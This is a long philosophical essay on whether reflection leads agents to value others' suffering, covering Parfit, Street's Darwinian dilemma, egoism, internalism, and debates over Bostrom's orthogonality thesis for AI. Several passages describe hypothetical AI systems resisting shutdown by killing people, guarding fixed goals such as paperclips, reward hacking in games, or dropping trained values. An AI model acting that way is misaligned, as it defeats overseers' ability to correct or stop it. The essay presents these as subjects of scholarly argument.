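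Smith has since changed his mind about the argument. He still thinks that morality is based on reason, but he writes that the book's route "leads to a dead end". He now starts from the idea that agents are parts of the world that can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it, and he argues that this makes all reflective agents subject to moral requirements. He expects these requirements to be broadly deontological, meaning that they consist of duties and not simply a requirement to produce the best outcome. Such duties might forbid torturing another agent without requiring anyone to help a starving deer.

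### Parfit on agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit relied on a claim that most people find hard to deny, that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony. His target was a family of theories that Parfit (2001) calls desire-based, on which all practical reasons come from the agent's desires or aims. He thought that reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing. T. R. Edward sets out the argument that Parfit gave in *On What Matters* (2011), which asks us to imagine someone who doesn't care about agony that he will feel later:

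1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism about reasons, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, implies that he has no such reason.

So subjectivism about reasons is false.

A subjectivist can avoid this conclusion by dropping the word "present". When the agony comes, the man will want desperately for it to stop, and perhaps that future desire gives him a reason now. This amendment is sensible, but if a desire that he doesn't have yet and doesn't care about can give him a reason, it becomes harder to explain why other people's desires can't.

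The subjectivist can also reject the first premise, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had already described a man whose case makes this hard. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. His preferences are consistent and he has the facts right, so if he is still irrational, rationality must require more than consistency and correct information.

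Sharon Street answered this in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street thinks that what an agent has reason to do depends on which of its values would survive if it tested them against each other and against the facts. She calls characters like Parfit's man ideally coherent eccentrics. Another is an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and has no other value that conflicts with this. She thinks such characters, if they exist, are making no mistake, although the rest of us would have every reason to stop Caligula. This sounds wrong partly because we imagine an ordinary person with one bizarre trait. An ordinary person who scheduled agony for Tuesdays would have plenty of other values that conflicted with that choice, and so would be mistaken by his own standards.

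Street's defence of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays depends on filling in the details of his case. Richard Yetter Chappell describes her two versions in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges Tuesday's agony, and on Tuesday he tries everything to escape it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week, so on Monday he seems to be mistreating another person more than reasoning badly. In the second version, the man, whom Chappell calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Some quirk of his species' evolution makes him detach from pain at regular intervals, as a Buddhist monk might detach from the pain of hot coals. He has the sensation but hardly suffers, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays seems quite reasonable.

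Chappell objects that Indy isn't the person Parfit had in mind. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday from the fact that he no longer minded the pain. His preferences respond to a difference in the experience, whereas Parfit's man responds to the date. To separate the two, Chappell has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. He would feel the Tuesday suffering in full, even if experimenters had to brainwash him into thinking it was Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

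This seems right about Indy, but it doesn't refute Street's general position. She can accept that a man who chooses the worse suffering because of its date is extremely strange, and still ask what mistake he has made. Hauke, in *Against Subjectivism*, says that the man fails to treat like cases alike, since pain feels no different on Tuesdays. That objection doesn't apply to someone who is indifferent to all future pain. Hauke replies that consistency isn't enough and that pain merits avoidance, but Street and Parfit's disagreement is about whether it does for an agent who doesn't care. It is also hard to say which attitudes to time are irrational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it "surprisingly challenging" to justify the common-sense view even of familiar attitudes, such as preferring our suffering to be in the past.

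Street's other reply addresses why most people remain sure that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid the agony.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example, adapted from Richard Joyce, to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. These arguments treat natural selection as something like the pill, because it gave us many of our values for reasons unrelated to whether they were correct.

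Street (2006) gives the most influential argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She begins with judgements found in nearly every culture. People think that they have a reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but creatures that acted on them would have endangered themselves and attacked their own young.

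Street argues that natural selection shaped older, wordless tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that human judgements grew out of these. She doesn't think genes contain moral principles. If we had evolved more like lions, mothers might hold nothing against a male that killed their offspring and might soon mate with him. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only for its use to the community. She grants that the evolutionary details are speculative and says her argument depends on their being roughly right.

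Moral realists then have to explain how selection relates to the independent moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, forming our values was like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could have arrived at the truth only by an extraordinary coincidence.

If moral realists say that evolution's influence on our moral judgements is related to the moral truths, the obvious explanation is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect those truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that these judgements spread because they made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce. The judgement that we should return favours works a bit like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. Believing that we should return favours could be useful whether or not it was true, whereas believing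 that there is a cliff ahead is useful mainly when there is one.

Realists often reply that people don't just accept the values evolution gave them, but correct the errors through reflection. This reply is central to the hope that every agent will converge on the moral truth. Street accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she argues that it has no independent standard, because people can test a value only against their other values and non-moral facts. If all the values they start with are unreliable, they have only unreliable values to use in correcting the others.

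If Street is right, a million years of debate would bring the two civilisations no closer to an independent moral truth, unless they had been lucky in their starting values. Debate could still change those values. Street thinks a man who believes outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that belief would not survive comparison with the rest of what he values. But that depends on what else he values, so her argument makes it more plausible that the values a civilisation ends up with depend on the ones it started with.

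She also considers the suggestion that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability, as is knowledge of astrophysics, which didn't help our ancestors have more children. She replies that grasping moral truths would take a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to arise by accident. This seems to be one of the weaker parts of her case, because no specialised ability is needed if general reasoning can work out moral truths. She would then have to rely on her earlier point that reasoning about values needs values to start from.

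#### Whether pain escapes the argument

Street recognises that pain is one of the realist's strongest cases. She discusses only the reason a person's own pain gives that person, because she thinks that if realism fails there, it will certainly fail for other people's pain. Then she asks whether a sensation has to be disliked to count as pain.

Suppose a sensation can count as pain even if the person feeling it doesn't dislike it. A patient with a broken leg might take a drug that stops him minding the pain, and then a better drug that makes him enjoy it. He should still let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to end it. Suppose instead that a sensation must be disliked to count as pain. Then pain is bad at least partly because the creature feeling it dislikes it, so its badness depends on an attitude.

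Realists can accept the second option without giving up much. Street herself notes that although Hitler's depravity depended on his attitudes, realists think he was depraved whatever anyone's stance on the question. They can likewise say that a disliked sensation needs someone to dislike it, but that being in that state might be bad whatever anyone later thinks about it. The Tuesday man hates the pain on Tuesday but doesn't care about it on Monday. Street's argument shows that his hatred is part of what makes the pain bad, but not that his indifference on Monday is free of error.

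Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies to the main dilemma by considering whether pain is usually bad. If it is, then evolution led us to a true belief by making us averse to pain and inclined to think it bad, and it didn't need to detect moral truths to do so. If it isn't, then we are wrong about one of the things we are surest of, and the sceptical conclusion that realists find so implausible is correct. Either way, evolution gives realists no new reason to worry. This reply works for someone who is already entitled to believe that pain is bad, but an alien whose ancestors had evolved to prize injury could reason in the same way about the claim that injury is good.

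Chappell, in *Knowing What Matters*, accepts something like this but still defends realism. He argues that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge, wherever that psychology came from and whether or not they can show that it is more reliable than the alternatives. This may be the best defence of realism against Street, but it gives little reason to expect convergence. If moral knowledge requires the right psychology, agents who start with the wrong one may never acquire it by reflecting, and early influence on which kinds of minds come to exist would matter a great deal.

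Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that evolution selected for the ability to detect moral truths, which Street thinks science rules out, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. If the view is right, it gives us some reason to expect other evolved species to detect moral truths too, but no reason to expect this of minds that people designed.

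Bartle (2022) makes the boldest claim for pain in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. He grants that evolution has probably distorted many of our moral beliefs, but argues that realism is immune to evolutionary debunking when combined with a hedonistic utilitarianism that tells everyone to maximise valuable states of mind impartially. On the usual account of how evolution shapes moral belief, people have quick gut reactions and find arguments for them afterwards. Bartle thinks this account doesn't fit the belief that pain is bad. That is plausible, since people don't need a gut reaction to know that their burn hurts. But his argument faces the same difficulty as meta-ethical hedonism, that being aware of how pain feels isn't yet being aware that it is bad in the realist's sense. His theory is also impartial, and nobody feels the equal importance of a stranger's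 pain in the way they feel their own pain.

Dale and Saad add the practical worry that an AI system might change its values in response to a debunking argument, whether or not the argument is sound. Suppose developers train a system to care about suffering, and it later notices that the training would have given it this concern whether or not suffering was bad. If the system is a realist, it might treat the concern like the belief about baobabs and drop it. If it agrees with Street, it has no need to drop it, because on her view values don't have to match anything outside the agent and their origin doesn't discredit them. So concern for suffering might last longer in an agent that doesn't think the concern needs an objective foundation.

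### From one's own agony to everyone's

Suppose Parfit is right and every rational agent has a reason to avoid its own agony. Even the harshest ruler of the second civilisation could accept this and do nothing for anyone else. Getting to universal concern takes an argument like this one:

1. My agony gives me a reason to stop it.
2. This reason comes from what agony is like and doesn't depend on the agony being mine.
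3. Other people's agony is like mine.

So other people's agony gives me a reason to stop it too.

Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone, and agent-relative if it is a reason only for someone with a certain relation to what the reason concerns, as when a parent has a special reason to help their own child. The second premise amounts to the claim that agony gives agent-neutral reasons.

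Thomas Nagel defended a claim of this kind in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), partly by comparing altruism with prudence. If you will need to speak Italian next month, you have a reason to start learning it now, even if you don't feel like it. Nagel thought that someone who denies this fails to see that the future is as real as the present, and that someone who sees no reason to help others similarly fails to see themselves as one person among many who are equally real. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he allowed that some reasons are agent-relative but still held that pain gives agent-neutral ones. A person in severe pain would want it gone even if they had forgotten who they were, so their objection to it doesn't seem to depend on the pain being theirs in particular.

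This is a good description of what pain is like, but an egoist can explain it differently. The sufferer who has forgotten his name still wants *this* pain to stop, the one he is feeling, and he can pick it out as his own without knowing his name. The egoist can also agree that other people are fully real and that their pain is as bad for them as his is for him. He says that everyone, himself included, has a reason to stop their own pain. So he accepts the first and third premises and rejects the second, and it is hard to find a contradiction in his position.

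Henry Sidgwick was troubled that he could find no argument showing that rationality requires an egoist to care about others. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. If an egoist claims that his own happiness is good from that point of view, one can reply that other people's happiness must be equally good. But if he claims only that he himself ought to pursue his own happiness, the reply doesn't apply to him. In later editions Sidgwick added that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental, so each person is concerned with their own existence in a way they are not concerned with anyone else's. He concluded that egoism and universal benevolence both seem rational, and that unless something like a just God ensures they never conflict, reason can't settle which to follow when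 they do.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to break this tie by arguing, as Dale and Saad report, that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial values concerning universal benevolence. The argument has some force, because evolution explains very well why people favour themselves and their children, and much less well why anyone should think that a stranger on another continent matters just as much. But benevolence needs some idea of what is good for people, and evolution would have led us to believe that agony is bad for them whether or not it was true. If evolutionary origins discredit the egoist's concern for his own agony, they may discredit this belief as well, and then the benevolent agent no longer knows what to prevent. If the belief survives, the egoist may be able to keep his concern too.

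Another way to attack egoism is to question the distinction between persons. Egoists usually demand equal concern for all parts of one's own life. For example, Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, says that we should not postpone pains when we know that this would make them much worse. One can then ask why, if it doesn't matter *when* a pain is felt, it should matter so much *who* feels it. Sidgwick's egoist would answer that the difference between persons is deep, unlike the difference between times.

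Parfit's case of Division is meant to show that it isn't so deep. In the version that *The Time Relative Account of Interests* discusses, a man's body is fatally injured, and surgeons put half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical triplet brothers. Two people wake up who remember his life and have his character. He can't be both, since they are different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. So it seems that he no longer exists. But this is hardly as bad as ordinary death, because if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had survived. Parfit concluded that what matters is the psychological connection between a person now and some later person, rather than identity. This connection can be stronger or weaker.

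This is a problem for the egoist, who said that a pain matters to him because it will be *his*. He could give up that principle and care about later people to the degree that they are connected with him. But then he might care less about himself in forty years, and he would still care nothing for a stranger or a pig. He could also conclude that if identity doesn't matter, he has no special reason to care about his own future at all. Parfit saw this possibility and didn't think anyone could easily refute it. Doubts about identity bring an agent's reasons to care about himself closer in strength to his reasons to care about others, but both could end up weak. Adams (1989), in a review of *Reasons and Persons*, disputes the practical conclusions Parfit draws from his view of identity.

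A sadist can reject the same premise as the egoist. He hates his own agony and accepts that other people's agony is just like it, but denies that theirs gives him any reason to stop it. He also wants them to suffer. Telling him that his victims have every reason to escape won't help, because he already agrees, and that may be part of what he enjoys. If the second premise is true, he is mistaken, but he won't find the mistake by checking his facts or looking for contradictions. Another sadist could accept the whole argument and hurt people anyway. Smith mentions especially perverse agents who do something because of the very considerations they think count against it.

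Consistent egoists and sadists are probably rare among human beings, and the second civilisation isn't made up of them. Its citizens care about the pain of fellow citizens they have never met, so they already accept that a pain can matter to someone who doesn't feel it, and they can't use the egoist's defence. They have to explain why their concern stops at the border of their own group, and any reason they give, such as intelligence or the ability to keep agreements, is likely to exclude some of their own infants or include some outsiders. They could answer, without contradiction, that membership of the group is simply what matters to them. But arguments from consistency are much stronger against them than against an egoist. For early influence, this suggests that teaching an agent to care about at least some others for their own sake could lead it to care about more of them later, because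 reflection could extend a limited concern much more easily than it could create one.

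## Whether agents who judge suffering bad would act on it

Suppose a farmer in the second civilisation works through the arguments from consistency and concludes that her animals' suffering is bad, and suppose she is right and every agent who reflects for long enough comes to agree. Whether she then treats her animals differently depends partly on whether internalists are right that such a judgement always brings some motivation. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards externalism, which denies this.

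### Believing that suffering is bad and not caring

If externalism is true, the farmer can keep her new belief for the rest of her life and run the farm exactly as before. Forethought suggests that something like this happens when people come to believe they ought to give to charity but still don't. Externalists can accept that moral beliefs often change behaviour, and say that this happens when the believer also wants to do what is right, much as learning that the diamond is in box B affects Fred's choice only because he wants the diamond.

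Whether the agent acts then depends on exactly what it wants, and Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting what is best. Alice might help the poor and believe that this is best, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de re*, because she wants a particular thing that she happens to think is best. Or she might want the good *de dicto*, which means she wants to do whatever is best and would change course as she learned more. If the farmer wants the good *de dicto*, her discovery will give her a motive to close the sheds. But if she wants cheap meat and a prosperous village, and had merely assumed that these were best, the discovery may not give her any motive to close them.

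Forethought doubts that many people today have much of the open-ended kind of motivation. People rarely act as if they might be profoundly ignorant about morality. Mostly they want more of the things they like, including their own power. This seems roughly right, although some people give up meat or give away much of their income because an argument persuaded them.

Advocates of early influence could try to instil either a hatred of suffering or a desire to do whatever is right. An agent that hates suffering can act against it without making any moral discovery, while one that wants to do what is right will act against it only if it finds out that suffering matters, and will stop if it becomes convinced of the opposite. Under externalism, early influence could be worthwhile even if everyone were certain to discover that suffering is bad, because the discovery wouldn't by itself make anyone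 care.

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Brian Tomasik, 2011) gives two objections to the view that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would discover the moral truth and therefore do the right thing. Tomasik thinks that a world without moral truths is the simpler hypothesis. Even if there are such truths, he asks, "why should a superintelligence care"? Many brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway, because the harm to the animals doesn't motivate them strongly enough. A superintelligence could be like them, and it might lack even the slight empathy for animals that most of them have.

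The example shows that knowing about suffering isn't enough to change what people do. It is less clear that these people judge the suffering bad and remain unmoved. Some may think that an animal's suffering doesn't matter, so they judge only some suffering bad. Others may think it bad and feel some reluctance, but like meat more. To support externalism, the example would have to include someone who sincerely thinks the suffering is bad and feels no reluctance at all, and it is hard to tell such a person from someone who only says so. The hens are no better off in any of these cases, but people who think animals don't matter would need an argument to change, while the reluctant ones might need only a cheap substitute for meat.

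An indifferent superintelligence might also cause new suffering. Tomasik writes that a paperclip maximiser like Yudkowsky's, if generally intelligent, would want to do science, possibly including experiments on sentient creatures, and would need large numbers of intelligent robots, some of which might be able to suffer. He thinks some machines of this kind would cause much more suffering than an AI designed to be humane, but others, such as one that wanted to minimise cancer, might cause less.

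### Choosing not to find out

If internalism is true, the farmer's new belief gives her some motivation to close the farm, but she may still think she would lose too much by closing it.

Forethought discusses an argument that even a weak motivation to do good could be enough in a very rich future. As people get richer, extra spending on themselves tends to benefit them less. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, whereas saving a second child does about as much good as saving the first. So people who become millions of times richer might spend almost everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. That would help suffering animals a great deal, but some selfish wants have no limit. People might want ever more years of bliss, or more galaxies than their rivals have. Today's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year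 at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return, though they are already rich enough that one might have expected their selfish wants to be running out. This is only weak evidence against the argument, since some of them may be planning to give later.

The farmer can also avoid the motivation altogether. If she expects that an honest look at her animals' lives would make her want to close the farm, and she doesn't want to close it, she has a reason not to look. Forethought thinks this may be why people dislike being lectured about their duty to give to charity. So even if internalism is true, many people could deliberately avoid learning the moral truth, though they would act on it if they knew it.

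This position is slightly unstable. If the farmer has good evidence that a better-informed version of herself would think farming wrong, she already has some evidence that it is wrong, and an internalist should expect even that suspicion to bother her a little. An agent that reasoned perfectly could hardly ignore the suspicion, but real people often do. Forethought guesses that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien.

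Those idealised selves could try to explain their reasons, but Forethought doubts that this would always work, because an argument that would persuade someone after millions of years of thought might not persuade them in an evening. It compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. That comparison fits some possible discoveries about suffering, such as that a certain kind of computation is in agony, but it doesn't fit the farmer, who can follow the argument about hens in an afternoon. The conclusion that suffering is bad is also much less strange than a complete theory of the best possible future might be. Agents are more likely to refuse because of what they would have to give up, which is little for someone who has to change their diet but enormous for a civilisation that runs its economy on machines that can feel.

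An agent that refuses in this way fails the first of the five steps, reflecting openly. Dung describes another way internalism can give false comfort. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics, give other people wise moral advice, and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Philosophers call such people amoralists, and critics of internalism use them as counterexamples. Strict internalists usually admit that such a professor could exist, but reply that she isn't really judging anything to be wrong, because she is using the word without fully meaning it or lacks the concept. Strict internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It rules out an unmoved agent who judges suffering bad, but not an unmoved agent who knows everything about suffering and can recite every argument against it. Strict internalists would say that this agent fails at the second step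 instead of the fourth.

Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. The farmer probably meets these conditions, but an AI system might not.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence puts almost no limit on an agent's final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill to reduce suffering, make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach.

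Hume's view of belief and desire would support the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent could have stronger desires that override them, or it could be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could lack the faculty needed to do so and still outwit everyone who has it.

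The thesis concerns which agents could exist. There is a separate argument that an agent with a bad goal would tend to keep it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard at that moment is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost certainly lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Unlike the farmer, who refused to reflect for fear of where it would lead, the machine can reflect as much as it likes and still keep its goal.

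Some agents would still have reason to change their own goals. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing produces more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on an agent's environment to refute the strong version of the thesis, which says that almost any intelligence and almost any goal can go together in every environment. The cases are consistent with the weak version, which says only that for almost any such pair there is some environment where they can go together. Bostrom adds that an agent might already want to become compassionate, or might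 change its goals so that others would trust it enough to make deals. None of these agents changes its goal because it has learned that the new one is morally better.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips and change its goal for that reason. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what Lindenfors was questioning.

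Häggström thinks the machine would abandon its paperclips if three things were true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and anyone who learns it must act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts it but doesn't rule it out. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends the second condition. It argues that to take over the world, an AI would have to grasp facts about mathematics and about what is possible, which are no more physical than moral facts, so it should be able to grasp moral facts too. This argument is reasonable if moral facts exist, but the machine could still be like the amoral professor and know them without being moved by them. The third condition is also stronger than ordinary internalism, which guarantees only some motivation to act morally.

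### Whether real intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, but more of it. When they say that intelligence can serve any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal that someone else has set. A foot soldier needs instrumental intelligence to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

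Müller and Cannon then imagine a superintelligent machine built to win at Go. In stories about AI catastrophe, such a machine works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everybody would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the Go board would never think that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go. They see no principled place to draw the line. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might stay inside the game and not threaten humanity's survival, while a machine with general intelligence should be able to reconsider its goals.

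Häggström replies that a machine that values only winning at Go can consider thoughts such as "some things are better than winning at Go" and "stabbing people is bad", but will reject some of them, just as a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", as it does for this machine, the first thought is false. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the machine can agree that stabbing people is bad and have no interest in the fact. Dung makes the same point about motives. A superintelligence might give better answers than any human about what it ought to do and still have no wish to do it, and it would be able to revise its goals but would not want to.

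The replies seem right about a machine with a single fixed goal. Müller and Cannon are right that the machine could examine its goal, but it would need a standard to examine it by, and intelligence alone doesn't supply one. People don't have this problem because they have many goals, which are often vague or in conflict. The general wants to win the war as well as the battle, and the adult wants the child to enjoy the game. Häggström thinks people are flexible partly because they are confused about what they ultimately want. An AI system with many conflicting goals, including a little sympathy, might revise them much as a person would. This makes convergence more plausible for some AI systems, but it depends on someone having given them that sympathy.

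### Whether learning to think requires learning to care

A stronger challenge to the orthogonality thesis would show that a mind can't become highly intelligent without acquiring some moral concern. Dung says that refuting the thesis would take something like this, a proof that certain abilities require certain final goals. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) gives reasons to think that moral learning and general learning may have a common basis, though he doesn't claim to offer such a proof.

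Much of Railton's evidence comes from small children. Babies have to predict the people around them, which pushes them to represent what others want and believe, even when it differs from what they want and believe. They also have to trust people before they have proof that those people are reliable, or they could never learn whom to trust. By their second year, children will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, they will resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it unfair or harmful. They seem to work much of this out for themselves, as they do with language.

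Railton also argues that human intelligence is largely social. Two-year-old humans and chimpanzees are about equally good at solving problems alone, but only the humans spontaneously work together and share the results. Psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Some manipulative people do very well, but they do so by exploiting communities that more trustworthy people built. Railton thinks an AI system could give weight to other people's goals for their own sake without sharing their feelings, and that this concern might be hard to remove without damaging the system's intelligence.

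Dung replies that this again confuses moral understanding with moral motivation. That reply is somewhat hasty, because Railton is talking about a capacity to respond appropriately to harm, and the children he describes do help. Railton's argument has a more serious limit if the question is about everyone's suffering. The benefits of cooperation explain why a mind would learn to treat useful partners well, but not why it would care about a hen or a starving deer, which have nothing to offer it. Railton acknowledges that as children become more socially skilled, they also come to favour members of their own group. A mind that learned ethics this way might resemble a citizen of the second civilisation who is honest and helpful to other citizens but farms animals in crowded sheds.

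A superintelligence might not need human partners for long. Railton suggests it would see that humans are worth more as partners than as servants. That may be true while humans know things it doesn't, but later it could work with copies of itself, which would share its goals and so wouldn't need to be won over by kindness.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect evolved minds to care about something, but mostly about their own survival. Wolves, for example, learn a great deal about deer in order to hunt them, without coming to care whether deer suffer.

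### From what is possible to what is likely

Much of the disagreement about orthogonality comes from treating a claim about what could exist as a claim about what probably will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that go by the same name. The weakest is that high intelligence can in principle go with almost any motivation. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will be hostile or indifferent to us. The strongest is that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's motivation from its intelligence, so an AI's goals will be like a random draw from an enormous range and will almost certainly be bad for humans. Arguments for the weakest claim give almost no support to the other two. For example, showing that an AI could care only about making paperclips doesn't show that such an AI is likely.

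Evidence about what is likely has to come from how people build AI systems. Dung points to reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as possible under a rule its designers choose. Researchers can train systems to excel under an immense variety of such rules, including badly written ones. For example, some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended. This suggests that, in practice, systems can fairly easily combine skill with many different goals. But Dung leaves open whether designers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence using any rule at all, and whether the same holds for systems trained in other ways.

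*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several reasons intelligence and good motives might go together. Modelling social behaviour might require some real sense of social responsibility, as Railton's argument would suggest. Copying evolved brains might be the easiest way to build advanced AI, and the copies might keep human motives. Perhaps most importantly, nearly everyone who builds AI wants it to have motives that humans can live with, so if giving it such motives is about as easy as giving it any others, most AI systems will have them.

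That last possibility is encouraging, but if powerful AI systems care about suffering because their developers wanted them to, their concern comes from early influence, not from convergence through reflection. The systems would probably also inherit the limits of their developers' concern. Almost every developer wants an AI system that doesn't harm its users, but far fewer have thought about what it should do for hens or for other machines that might feel.

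Other possibilities lie between agents ending up with almost any goal and all of them ending up with the same one. Häggström, following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals, which may lead to one of a limited number of stable end points. Each end point would attract agents that started close enough to it. If some of these end points include concern for suffering, early influence would only have to start an agent close enough to one of them, without giving it exactly the right values. Further reflection would then strengthen what its teachers had begun.

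## Why reflection could lead different agents to different values

If reflection can stably end in more than one place, agents who start with different values may reach different end points. Anti-realists have a general reason to expect this, because they think there are no independent moral truths for reflection to find. Something else, perhaps shared origins or trade, would have to bring agents with different values into agreement. Reflection alone may not be enough, because it requires choices that facts and logic don't settle (the free parameters of an idealizing procedure), and different agents can choose differently.

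### A dilemma for anti-realists

Anti-realists can agree that people make mistakes about what to value. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew it was a robot with no feelings. A subjectivist can say that Alfred is mistaken, because what is valuable for him depends on what he would value after idealized reflection.

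This answer works only if something determines which idealizing procedure counts, and Forethought argues that anti-realists then face a dilemma:

1. Either one idealizing procedure is correct for everyone, whatever they think of it, or each agent's own attitudes determine which procedure is correct for that agent.
2. If one procedure is correct for everyone, there is an objective fact about how agents ought to form their values. Anti-realists are suspicious of facts like this.
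3. If each agent's attitudes determine the procedure, agents with different attitudes can follow different procedures and end up with different values.

So anti-realists have no general reason to expect convergence. Different procedures might still lead to the same values, but anyone who expects this has to explain why.

An anti-realist could accept objective standards of reasoning while rejecting objective moral truths. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2022), in *Science-informed normativity*, has some sympathy for this combination, because results in probability theory and decision theory put increasingly strong limits on how a rational agent can behave. But these limits still leave room for different values. Carlsmith describes Francene, who would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, in San Francisco than Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than New York. She will pay to swap each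 ticket for one she prefers until she is back where she started with less money. She can see that she must drop one of the three preferences, but dropping any of them would make her consistent, and each choice leaves her with a different favourite city.

### Who chooses the procedure

Idealizing a paperclip maximiser is easy if its programmers wrote its goal into its code, because one can imagine it with more knowledge and the same goal. Human values are an incoherent mix of desires, judgements and habits, which subjectivists want idealized reflection to make coherent. They can't require the reflection procedure to preserve a person's true values, because on their view those values are whatever the right procedure produces. But some procedures are plainly wrong, such as skilled brainwashing, which could make almost anyone value almost anything.

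Full information seems like the natural test, and it would correct Alfred, but a being that had it would hardly be a person. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. It admits that the machines probably aren't conscious and that it can't explain their appeal, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong, and he asks whether there is any answer. An advocate for farmed animals would be in the same position if a vastly enlarged version of herself reported that their pain didn't matter. Hume's view of desire gives another reason to doubt the test, because on that view you can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts alone, even if you have all of them.

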